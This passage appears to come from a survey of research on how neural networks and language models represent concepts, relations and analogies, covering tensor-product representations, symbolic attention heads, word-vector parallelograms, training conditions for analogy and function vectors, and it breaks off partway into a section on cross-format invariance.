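*Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for combining the two traditions. Human concepts have fuzzy boundaries and degrees of similarity, but people also define them, relate them and build theories out of them. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can plausibly account for all of these features and are the most promising candidate so far. They present this as a way to unify earlier proposals, including symbolic ones. Distances between vectors can explain why people accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird". Methods descended from the tensor product can encode trees, graphs, logic and even complete programming languages.

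They use an example from computing to explain how a vector gets its meaning. A program can represent the fraction *a*/*b* as the pair (*a*, *b*) and add two fractions by the rule (*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*). Here *a* is the numerator only because of its role in the rules for adding and multiplying. In the same way, a concept's vector would get its meaning from its relations to other vectors and from the computations that use them.

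The argument shows at most that vectors are sufficient. Because vectors can encode any program, this rules out very little about how a particular mind or model works. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this in part, since they don't endorse any existing model as correct. They also suggest that binding a cause to its arguments could be as simple as adding vectors, but addition would give "John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John" the same result unless the vectors already included their roles. Smolensky et al. (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, likewise show that a transformer can run any symbolic program compiled into it. They note that this result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn.

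### Tensor products in trained networks

In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy argued that neural networks learn symbolic structure, and described the result as "vectors that act like symbols".

McCoy and colleagues test this by trying to replace a network's activity with a formula. They guess what the roles are, such as each letter's position in a list, and fit a tensor-product formula to the network's activity vectors. The fitting learns one vector for each filler, one for each role, and a final linear step that resizes the result. They then feed the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of the real activity and count how often the network's output is still correct.

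One of their networks reversed lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each role gave a letter's position from both ends, the network was right at least 99.98 percent of the time in all ten training runs. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to plain addition, the formula did very poorly. But plain addition worked well for networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. So the method does not find order in every network. Adding roles didn't always help, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had 21.

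McCoy and colleagues then found that, in seven language models, the vector at a full stop contained enough information for a separately trained decoder to reconstruct a simple preceding sentence. The decoder worked just as well on vectors computed from a formula with subject, verb and object roles. That decoder is a kind of probe, so the result doesn't show that the models use this structure. In a stronger test, they replaced vectors inside OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with ones computed from this kind of formula. They did this at every layer, for the variable parts of each problem. With the best roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, which were arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three kinds of grammar exercise.

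The formula also let them edit one part of a structure. While the model worked on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the pattern for 3 in its position and added the pattern for 8. This should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8 percent of the time. They could also make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent. To change a word, they usually needed to edit only its own vectors, but moving a word to a new role worked well only when they also edited the vectors at other words.

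A network could pass these tests with a separate, arbitrary pattern for each combination, such as "cats as subject". Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized Hinton's combined descriptors for this. To check whether the networks worked this way, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as C in third place, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the patterns were arbitrary, the formula could do no better than guess the order of *n* unseen combinations, which succeeds once in *n*! tries, or one in six for three letters. The formula did much better than guessing on lists with several unseen combinations in every type of letter network except one, and also on the language models' vectors for lists and sentences. This result is hard to explain unless the networks combine roles and fillers in a regular way.

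The experimenters chose the roles, however, and a good fit shows only that some tensor product can substitute for the activity. Other role schemes might fit equally well. For complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted the full-stop vectors better than roles based on grammar. None of the tasks tested analogy. A model that can represent who hit whom has the information structural alignment requires, but it still has to match one situation to another.

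### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at how models apply an abstract rule. They gave models two examples of a pattern made from random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the incomplete "ks ixe". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B was right 95 percent of the time, although the tokens' meanings were no help. Yang and colleagues traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

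1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third item of each example attend to the earlier item that matches it. They copy mainly that item's position in the example, producing a vector that means roughly "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt gather these vectors from the completed examples and predict that the next item will also be the same as the first.
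3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" use that prediction to find the first item of the incomplete example and copy it to the output.

They used patching to test whether a head's output represents a variable or a literal token. For example, an ABA prompt that ends in "ks ixe" and an ABB prompt that ends in "ixe ks" both have the answer "ks". Moving a head's output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt should leave the answer unchanged if the output represents the token "ks", but change it to "ixe" if the output represents "same as the second token". Patching at the places where the first two groups of heads should act shifted the model's output towards "ixe". They located the retrieval heads with a different comparison, which kept the rule and swapped the tokens.

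Removing any of the three groups of heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to near zero, whereas removing most other heads had little effect. Yang and colleagues found all three groups in every model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

These "symbols" are still vectors, and they aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups retain some information about the particular tokens. Even so, a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on a completely different set, so part of each vector represents the rule independently of the tokens. The symbolic induction heads are also largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two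 scores. A supporter of the geometric view could therefore describe the same mechanism as a vector that specifies a task. The symbolic description adds that the vector works as a pointer, which indicates where to find the answer without containing it.

To follow such a pointer, the model must keep track of which token fills which role. Yang and colleagues assume that it does this with binding IDs, which Feng and Steinhardt described in 2024. A model adds the same tag to the vectors of two items that belong together, such as a person and that person's job. Addition is enough because a transformer has a separate running vector at each position, so the tags don't blend. These tags resemble what Holyoak and Hummel wanted, a label that joins two items and leaves each recognizable, except that the transformer uses positions in the text instead of timing.

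The evidence is more mixed for analogies between words. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages for antonyms and synonyms, but the heads that mattered for one relation often did not matter for the other. The models seem to use the same general strategy for these tasks without using the same heads for every relation.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found that the three stages operate before a model has seen enough examples to answer reliably. Patching in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent on prompts with one example, and from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with none. The examples seem to strengthen a mechanism that training has already produced.

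### Variety in the training data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) qualify the earlier result, which Webb also worked on, by showing that a transformer can apply ABA and ABB rules without the full three-stage mechanism. They trained small transformers from scratch on these patterns. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two groups of heads. They kept the two possible answers in different parts of the final vector and, depending on the rule, rotated the correct one into the part that determines the output.

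To measure how far a model relied on an abstract rule, Li and Webb took the difference between its average activity for ABB and for ABA at the third token. They added this difference to new ABA prompts, did the reverse for ABB prompts, and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| Training data | Flip rate |
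|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 2 rules, 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 different tokens | 5% |
| 2 rules, 500 or more different tokens | close to 100% |
| 10 rules, 100 different tokens | 95% |

The models trained on 100 tokens and two rules answered new problems correctly even though their flip rate was only 5 percent. Correct answers therefore don't show that a model has an abstract variable. With much more training, these models' flip rates rose sharply too.

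A plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, so attention was unnecessary. In another test, each token appeared in only one role during training, as A or as B, and Li and Webb then reversed the roles. With 10,000 tokens, the plain network still made no errors. This is strong evidence against Holyoak and Hummel's claim that standard networks can't generalize a relation such as "same as" beyond their training examples, although every token had appeared somewhere in training. How the plain network implements the rule is unknown.

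As models of people, these networks still need too much data, because infants learn from far fewer examples. In his talk, McCoy proposed transferring the advantages of a symbolic learner into a network. He and his collaborators generated many small artificial languages from a symbolic model and used them to train a network to learn new languages of that kind. The network could then learn one from a few examples, as the symbolic learner could. The network took at most three minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the symbolic learner, and could also train on eight million words of English spoken to children.

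### What the four views predict

Few supporters of these views have said exactly what they expect to find inside a language model, so parts of this table are inferences from their general principles.

| Question | Distributed view | Geometric view | Symbolic view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does analogical structure come from in training? | Pressure to store many facts in few weights | Regularities in how words occur together | Machinery for variables, whether built in or learned | Varied data in which many fillers take the same roles |
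| Does a relation keep one representation across wordings? | Similar patterns that shift with context | Yes, one direction or matrix | Yes, exactly the same symbol | Yes, with traces of wording and content |
| Do models use these representations to solve analogies? | Yes; changing the shared pattern changes the answer | Yes; adding the relation's vector produces the answer | Only if they match roles explicitly | Yes; changing one role or filler changes the matching part of the answer |
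| Can models solve analogies built from unfamiliar material? | Less often as the material becomes less like the training data | Only if the new items get suitable vectors | Yes, if they have true variables; otherwise no | Mostly, with some loss because the variables aren't fully abstract |
| Does knowledge lie in whole patterns or separable features? | Whole patterns | Separable directions | Separate symbols and expressions | Separable role–filler parts, each spread over many units |

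## Where analogical structure comes from in training

When a model learns which words occur near which others, the step from man to woman in its word vectors becomes roughly parallel to the step from king to queen. For single words, the mathematics of co-occurrence counts explains this fairly well. It is less certain whether the same explanation extends to facts and relations, where most of the evidence comes from very small transformers.

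### Parallelograms in word counts

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, male or female. Two words occur near each other more often if they match on an attribute and less often if they differ on it. The main assumption is that each attribute acts independently, so the rate at which two words occur together, relative to chance, is the product of one factor for each attribute.

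Suppose the factor for royalty is 1.76 for a match and 0.24 for a mismatch, and the factor for sex is 1.24 or 0.76. These invented strengths give the following figures for "king":

| Word near "king" | Royalty factor | Sex factor | Rate relative to chance | Logarithm of the rate, plus 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.76 | 1.24 | 2.19 | 1.25 |
| queen | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| man | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.30 | −0.75 |
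| woman | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.18 | −1.25 |

Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. In the last column, a match on royalty adds 1 and a mismatch subtracts 1, while sex adds or subtracts 0.25. (The added 0.46 is the same for every pair of words, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.)

An embedding has to reproduce these numbers as dot products, and four short vectors do it exactly:

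- king = (1, 0.5)
- queen = (1, −0.5)
- man = (−1, 0.5)
- woman = (−1, −0.5)

The dot product of king and queen, for instance, is 1×1 + 0.5×(−0.5) = 0.75. Each coordinate holds one attribute, scaled by the square root of its strength. For "man is to woman as king is to ____", the parallelogram rule gives

woman − man + king = (−1, −0.5) − (−1, 0.5) + (1, 0.5) = (1, −0.5),

which is queen. The result is exact because changing a word's sex changes one coordinate by a fixed amount, whatever the word's other attributes are. It holds for any number of attributes, however much they differ in strength, and also when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other.

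word2vec never computes this table. But Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that its training pushes the dot products towards the logarithm of the rate relative to chance, which statisticians call pointwise mutual information, minus a constant. An embedding usually has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so it can't reproduce every entry. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), programs of this kind learn the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a matrix close to this one. In the example, an embedding with a single dimension would keep royalty and drop sex, so king and queen would have the same vector.

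### What goes wrong with raw counts

The logarithm matters. Write the strengths of the two attributes as *s*₁ = 0.76 and *s*₂ = 0.24. The rate before taking the logarithm is then

(1 ± *s*₁)(1 ± *s*₂) = 1 ± *s*₁ ± *s*₂ ± *s*₁*s*₂,

with a plus for each match and a minus for each mismatch. The last term is positive when the two words match on both attributes or on neither. To reproduce it, an embedding needs an extra coordinate that holds the product of a word's two attributes. If royal and male each count as +1, and their opposites as −1, that coordinate is *c* for king, −*c* for queen, −*c* for man and *c* for woman.

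In this coordinate, woman − man + king is *c* + *c* + *c* = 3*c*. Queen is at −*c*, so the sum misses it by 4*c*. With the strengths above, *c* is about 0.43, so the sum is about 1.7 from queen but only 1.3 from king.

A small embedding of raw counts can avoid this problem because it keeps the strongest patterns first, and the product of two strengths below 1 is weaker than either. This stops working when the strengths vary widely. If three attributes have strengths 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the product of the first two has strength 0.56, so an embedding with room for three patterns keeps that harmful product and drops the weakest attribute.

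Korchinski and colleagues simulated an artificial vocabulary of 256 words defined by eight binary attributes. Embeddings built from the logarithm of co-occurrence rates solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions. Embeddings built from the raw rates did well only under special conditions, and adding dimensions made them less accurate if the attributes varied much in strength.

### Wikipedia, and the missing pairs

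They then counted how often 10,000 words occurred near one another in Wikipedia, built embeddings directly from the counts, and tried them on the 19,544 questions of the word2vec test. Their formula for accuracy picks the nearest word in the whole vocabulary, so it has no bar on the question's own words. The logarithm again did better than the raw rates, and its accuracy levelled off instead of declining as they added dimensions. (Many pairs of words never meet, and zero has no logarithm, so they first added a small constant to every rate.)

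The theory also explains an odd finding by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, who reported in 2020 that analogies survive even if the training text never puts related words such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", near each other. Korchinski and colleagues imitated this by setting the co-occurrence counts for all the pairs in a relation to zero, and accuracy on Wikipedia fell very little.

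In the artificial vocabulary of 256 words, the table of co-occurrence counts has 65,536 entries, and only 256 of them link a word to its opposite-sex counterpart. Losing those entries does little harm because the others still reflect the effect of sex. "King" appears more often with male words in general, and that is enough to place it on the male side. Losing whole words does little harm either. When Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 percent of the 4,096 words in a twelve-attribute vocabulary and added random noise to the counts, the analogies still worked very well.

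Noise sets an upper limit on the useful number of dimensions, because an embedding that is too large starts to reproduce the noise. Compression only keeps this noise out, which is a smaller role than it has in Hinton's account. In the noiseless model, the parallelograms are already in the counts, and any embedding with more dimensions than there are attributes will have them.

Real words don't always fit a list of independent attributes. "Bank" has several meanings, and each tends to occur with different words. Many attributes also depend on others, since only animals can be mammals and only mammals can be dogs. Korchinski and colleagues left open how to treat such hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) models them by assuming that two words occur together less often the farther apart they are on a tree of categories, and derives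 the arrangement of the embeddings from that pattern. In real text, average co-occurrence counts do fall with distance in the tree. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends the theory to properties that vary continuously. Co-occurrence counts thus seem to shape other parts of the geometry besides parallelograms.

### Rival explanations of the same parallelograms

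Several earlier theories also start from word counts. "GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" (2014) conjectured that an analogy holds when ratios match. If "throne" is ten times as likely to appear near "king" as near "man", it should also be ten times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "woman". The two ratios should also match for every other word in the vocabulary. They match exactly in the model of independent attributes, because adding the royal attribute to a word multiplies its rate of appearing near "throne" by a factor that depends only on "throne".

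Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that matching ratios give parallelograms if the embedding reproduces the statistics perfectly. Their main theorem also requires that the four words of an analogy lie in one plane and that a certain product be the same for every pair in the relation. For "king" and "queen", this product is the probability of finding "queen" near "king" times the probability of finding "king" near "queen". In real embeddings, the logarithm of the product has a correlation above 0.5 with how close the two words are, which is decent support for the theorem. But the theorem can't apply if every co-occurrence of "king" and "queen" has been deleted from the training text, since the product is then zero. The attribute theory handles that case better.

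Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start instead from paraphrase. They count "king" as a paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together if the same words tend to appear near "king" as near the two combined. They proved that the embedding of "king" then equals the sum of the other two, plus error terms that measure how imperfect the paraphrase is and how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other. An analogy holds when adding and removing the same words turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". The proof is general, but Ethayarajh and colleagues objected that it came with no systematic evidence that real words behave this way.

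Older theories needed stronger assumptions. A 2016 theory assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski and colleagues object that all the patterns in the counts would then be equally strong, when their strengths vary widely. A 2017 theory assumed that all words are equally common.

Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, showed that the choice of training program matters little for recovering analogies. Their program only pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes the rest apart. It recovered analogies about as well as word2vec and finished in about 35 minutes, compared with 29 hours. They also proved a condition under which analogies form parallel lines, though not necessarily parallelograms. Suppose that, for every neighbouring word, the difference between its co-occurrence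 with "king" and with "queen" is the same multiple of the difference for "man" and "woman". Then the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", but the two have equal length only if the multiple is 1.

Parallelograms were indeed uncommon in their embeddings, where the rule found the expected word for 27 percent of all analogies. It found the word for 65 percent of 210 analogies selected because their counts closely fitted the condition and their multiple was near 1. So for many relations, the statistics of text produce differences between paired words that point in the same direction but vary in length.

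### Two sets of entities with the same relations

Word counts concern single words, but the analogy between the solar system and the atom depends on how things are related within each system. A network could learn this analogy from facts. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task to see when that happens. The task resembles Hinton's two family trees, except that the relations are random and the training includes some explicit correspondences.

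The task has two separate sets of entities. In the first set, every ordered pair of entities gets a relation label, drawn at random. The second set copies the labels, so if relation 17 leads from *a* to *b* in the first set, it also leads from *A* to *B* in the second. The network learns three kinds of facts, always by predicting the last item:

- atomic facts, such as "*a*, relation 17 → *b*"
- compositional facts, which chain two relations, such as "*a*, relation 17, relation 52 → *c*"
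- analogical facts, which use a special symbol *f* to name an entity's counterpart, such as "*a*, *f* → *A*"

Minegishi and colleagues left a tenth each of the compositional and analogical facts out of training. To name an entity's counterpart when that fact was left out, the network has to use the entity's relations to other entities, because entities have no other properties.

By default, the experiments used a transformer with one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. It first memorized the training facts, then learned to answer new compositional questions, and only later became able to name counterparts it had never seen. A larger set of entities delayed analogy much more than composition. Deleting atomic facts or holding back most of the analogical facts also hurt analogy far more than composition. When nine tenths of the analogical facts were held back, the network never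 learned to supply them.

These tests are small. The standard setting has 20 entities, which gives only ten analogical facts under the task's definitions. Holding back a tenth of them leaves one to test in each run, and Minegishi and colleagues averaged over three runs. They also found that analogy emerged with 100 entities, which strengthens the result.

Minegishi and colleagues give 10,000 relations as their standard setting, though elsewhere they describe 1,000 as very large. Each set of ten entities has only 90 ordered pairs, so a label rarely occurs twice within a set. A label therefore nearly identifies one particular pair of roles, and it appears once in each set. Few real relations are so informative. "Attracts", for example, holds between many things. When the researchers cut the number of relations to 100, the network did not learn the analogy at all.

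Labels might have this effect if the network applies each relation by adding a vector. If relation 17 adds *r*, then *b* = *a* + *r* and *B* = *A* + *r*, so *B* − *b* = *A* − *a*. Since relations connect every pair within a set, the same vector would separate each pair of counterparts, and the network could learn that vector as the meaning of *f*. But if relation 17 also led from *c* to *d*, then *d* − *c* would have to equal *b* − *a*, although nothing else in the task makes those pairs alike. With only 100 labels, such conflicts would be common. This remains a conjecture, because Minegishi and colleagues tested for an added vector only in the step between the sets.

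### Weight decay and size

Weight decay helped the family-tree network generalize, but here its effect depended on its strength. The standard network learned the analogy without weight decay. It learned the analogy sooner as weight decay was raised to 0.01 and then 0.1, but at 1 it never did, even though it could still answer new compositional questions.

Network size also had a mixed effect. Networks with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned the analogy. Those with 128 or 256 learned it more often, but 512 made it harder again. Composition improved steadily as the vectors got larger. Deeper networks did worse at analogy under the standard settings, but Minegishi and colleagues later found that depth itself was not the obstacle, since deeper networks could do well with a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

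The idea that networks share structure between the two sets to save weights fits the failure at 512 and the results with moderate weight decay. It doesn't fit the failure at 64, because the pressure to share should be strongest in the narrowest networks, unless 64 numbers were too few for the task. The network could also lose an analogy it had learned. With 1,000 relations and no weight decay, accuracy on unseen counterparts rose and then fell as training continued, while the vectors of the two sets drifted out of alignment. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that fitting the training facts more and more closely destroyed the shared arrangement. At the least, a network can learn the analogy without pressure to save weights, but nothing in particular makes the network retain it.

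### Alignment, then an added vector

Minegishi and colleagues divide the learned mechanism into two parts. The embeddings of the two sets develop matching arrangements, and the network then maps one arrangement to the other by adding a vector.

They measured the first part with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. For every entity and its counterpart, it takes the distance between their embeddings, squares it, and adds up the results:

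energy = sum of |embedding of entity − embedding of counterpart|²

The energy fell substantially during training, and accuracy on unseen analogical facts rose afterwards. Plots of the embeddings, reduced to two dimensions, showed a jumble before training and two matching shapes afterward.

For the second part, they looked at how the network processes "*a*, *f*". The attention head at *f* increasingly attended to *a* and copied information about it into the vector at *f*. Since a transformer adds the copied information to the vector already there, the result is approximately *a* + *f*, which should point to *A*. To check this, they measured the cosine between the embedding of *f* and the step from the embedding of *a* to the output vector for *A* (the one the network uses to score *A* as an answer). The cosine rose together with accuracy, for both trained and unseen facts. This is the parallelogram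 rule, with *f* as the offset.

However, Dirichlet energy is a poor measure of parallelogram structure. It depends on how close counterparts are, whereas a parallelogram requires the offsets between them to be equal. Two invented layouts show the difference.

| Layout | *a* and *A* | *b* and *B* | Offsets | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart, equal offsets | (0, 0) and (3, 0) | (0, 1) and (3, 1) | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 9 + 9 = 18 |
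| Close together, unequal offsets | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The first layout is a perfect parallelogram, yet it has nine times the energy of the second, in which no single vector could serve as *f*. Energy would be lowest, at zero, if counterparts had identical vectors, but then *a* and *A* would be indistinguishable. Energy also depends on the length of the vectors, and Minegishi and colleagues note that it can rise late in training just because the embeddings grow. The cosine measure is much better evidence for a shared offset, and the case for the mechanism depends mostly on it.

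### The same pattern across the layers of Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The prompt contained a small analogy. Item 1 has relation *a* to item 2 and relation *b* to item 3. Item 6 has relation *a* to item 4 and relation *b* to item 7. Given that item 1 corresponds to item 6, the model had to say which item corresponds to item 3. The smaller model gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 74 percent.

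The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When Minegishi and colleagues wrote the same problem in the notation of their artificial task, the model gave 6 a probability of 41 percent and 7 a probability of 27 percent. When they removed the brackets and letters that marked the items, the probability of 7 fell to 9 percent. In the successful version, the model could also have reached 7 through a shortcut, since 3 comes after a *b* and 7 is the only other item that does. This shortcut requires only a simple form of matching by role.

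For the successful prompt, they calculated the Dirichlet energy between corresponding items at each layer, and applied the model's final output step there to measure the probability of 7. The energy began to fall in the later layers, and the probability of 7 rose at about the same point. For problems with more items, the peak came in later layers. Llama models behaved similarly, and so did the larger Gemma model on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

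In the small transformer the alignment developed over training steps, while in Gemma it develops from layer to layer within a single run, with the weights fixed. The evidence for this similarity is largely a fall in energy between counterparts, which would also occur if all the items' vectors drew closer together. The two-dimensional plots, in which the sets line up by layer 21, are therefore better evidence of alignment than the energy curve.

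Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about mechanisms is correlational, and suggest patching as a next step. They also note that their task is easier than real analogy because a special symbol marks when to give the counterpart, the two sets don't overlap, and the match between them is perfect. Without the symbol, the network still learned to find counterparts but levelled off at a lower accuracy. Replacing some of the copied relations with random ones steadily reduced its success.

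### When shared properties make vectors alike

A third line of work studies analogy as extension, in which a network applies what it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas. In the onion network, the designer supplied the unit that all apes shared. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) ask how a network could learn that overlap itself when the items start with nothing in common.

In one example from Xu and colleagues, a network learns that a chair is used for resting, a sofa is used for resting, and a sofa is furniture. It should then infer that a chair is furniture. They analysed a simplified transformer with one attention step followed by layers that only multiply and add. They assumed that the items' embedding vectors have very many entries and start at right angles to one another, and that training starts from tiny weights and proceeds in small steps. Training first adjusts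 the attention step, including the matrix that transforms each item's vector, and then the output layer.

Under these conditions, they proved that the network makes the inference without error. "Chair" and "sofa" both have to produce the answer "resting", so training pushes their transformed vectors in the same direction. Suppose the vectors start as (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), and training adds 1 to the third entry of each. They become (0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99. The output layer then learns to map the vector for "sofa" to "furniture". The simplest weights that do this point along that vector. If they give "sofa" a score of 1, they give "chair" a score of 0.99. The proof requires the facts about shared uses to appear more often in training than the facts about categories, although equal numbers also worked in experiments.

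The order in which the network learns the facts matters. If it first learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and then that a sofa is furniture, it correctly infers that a chair is furniture. If it instead learns last that a sofa is used for resting, it fits all three facts but does no better than chance on whether a chair is furniture. By the time it learns what chairs and sofas have in common, their vectors already point in unrelated directions.

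That failure follows partly from the proof's setup, because the second phase of training changes only the output layer and can't bring the vectors together. Xu and colleagues therefore trained whole networks, including GPT-2, on artificial facts of the same form. They also fine-tuned three pretrained language models on facts in ordinary English. The table gives the share of correct inferences.

| Model | All facts together | Category facts last | Shared-use facts last |
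|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), English | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion), English | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion), English | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The results for artificial facts match the theory closely. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the paired items was 0.995 when the model learned all the facts together and 0.43 when the shared-use facts came last. The English results also support the theory but are harder to interpret. A pretrained model may already know that chairs are furniture, which could explain why Llama still got 53 percent under the worst order. The last phase of training may also have made the models forget some of the category facts. In Qwen 3, the cosine between whole vectors was nearly the same for all three orders. The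 expected difference appeared only when Xu and colleagues compared just the most active fifth of the units in the feed-forward blocks.

The same theory covers some chains of reasoning. Suppose a network learns that *a* leads to *b* and that *b* leads to *c*, and must infer that *a* leads to *c*. It can do so only if its vectors for *a* and *b* are alike. Xu and colleagues proved that in their simplified network the vectors become alike only if the training data also contains the seemingly pointless fact that *b* leads to *b*, which gives *a* and *b* a shared answer. GPT-2 got 99.7 percent of such chains right when its training data included these facts and none when it didn't. The network that Minegishi and colleagues trained learned to chain relations without these facts, but its training examples included nine tenths of the chains.

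Xu and colleagues suggest that their definition extends to proportional analogies if a pair such as king and queen is treated as a single item. Their proofs don't cover how a network would learn to represent a pair that way. The mechanism also makes two vectors nearly the same, which works for similar items such as chairs and sofas. In an analogy between the solar system and the atom, however, the sun and the nucleus have to stay distinct while holding corresponding places in their systems. This is why the network in the two-set task needed an offset between counterparts as well as a matching arrangement.

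## Whether a relation keeps one representation across wordings

Someone who knows what "opposite" means can use the idea in English or French, and in multiple-choice or open-ended questions. If a language model has a single abstract representation of the relation, the same activity should appear in all these cases. Researchers have found activity that comes close to this, but in the models they have compared most carefully, it influences the answers less than other activity that changes with the wording.

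### Function vectors

The work began with a method for carrying a task from one prompt to another. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, prompts that listed several words with their opposites and ended with a new word. They averaged the model's activity at the last position over many such prompts. When they added this average to the model's activity as it processed a single word with no examples, the model produced the word's opposite 24.3 percent of the time. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Hendel and colleagues made the same discovery at about the same time.

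Todd and colleagues then used patching to find the attention heads that carried the task:

1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". The examples no longer show the relation, so the model usually gives "dirty" a lower probability.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the probability of "dirty" with the replacement minus the probability without it.
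4. Repeat this for every head, and average the effects over many prompts and tasks. Keep the heads with the largest effects (10 of the 448 in GPT-J).
5. Add up those heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for "opposite".

The same heads serve every task, but their average outputs differ from task to task. Todd and colleagues added each function vector to the running vector at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and that of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. (They counted only words that the model got right when it had ten examples.)

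Researchers add a function vector like an offset, but it triggers further calculation in later layers instead of leading straight to the answer. This lets the antonym vector handle a symmetric relation, which a fixed offset cannot. The dependence on later layers is probably why the vector's effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added it near the end of the network.

Todd and colleagues also concluded that function vectors were robust to changes in context. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent without it. Across 20 other prompt formats without examples, the vectors for the six tasks gave an average accuracy of 40 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the unaided model. These tests show that a vector taken from one kind of prompt can be used in another,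 but they don't show that a different kind of prompt would produce the same vector.

### The same task from examples and from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors computed from two kinds of prompt. For the task of naming capitals, one kind gives the model examples, such as Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago, and the other instructs it to map a country to its capital. The study used several Llama models and up to 50 sets of questions.

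Vectors made from instructions also raised accuracy on prompts without examples, in the best models from below 20 percent to above 50. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors made from examples. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Chance would give fewer than one, so the mechanisms overlap, but only a little.

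Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, which weakens this evidence.

### Seven relations in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for activity that stays the same when a prompt's format changes. They tested seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories (apple–fruit), causes and effects (rain–wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. For each relation, they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran all 1,050 prompts on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5.

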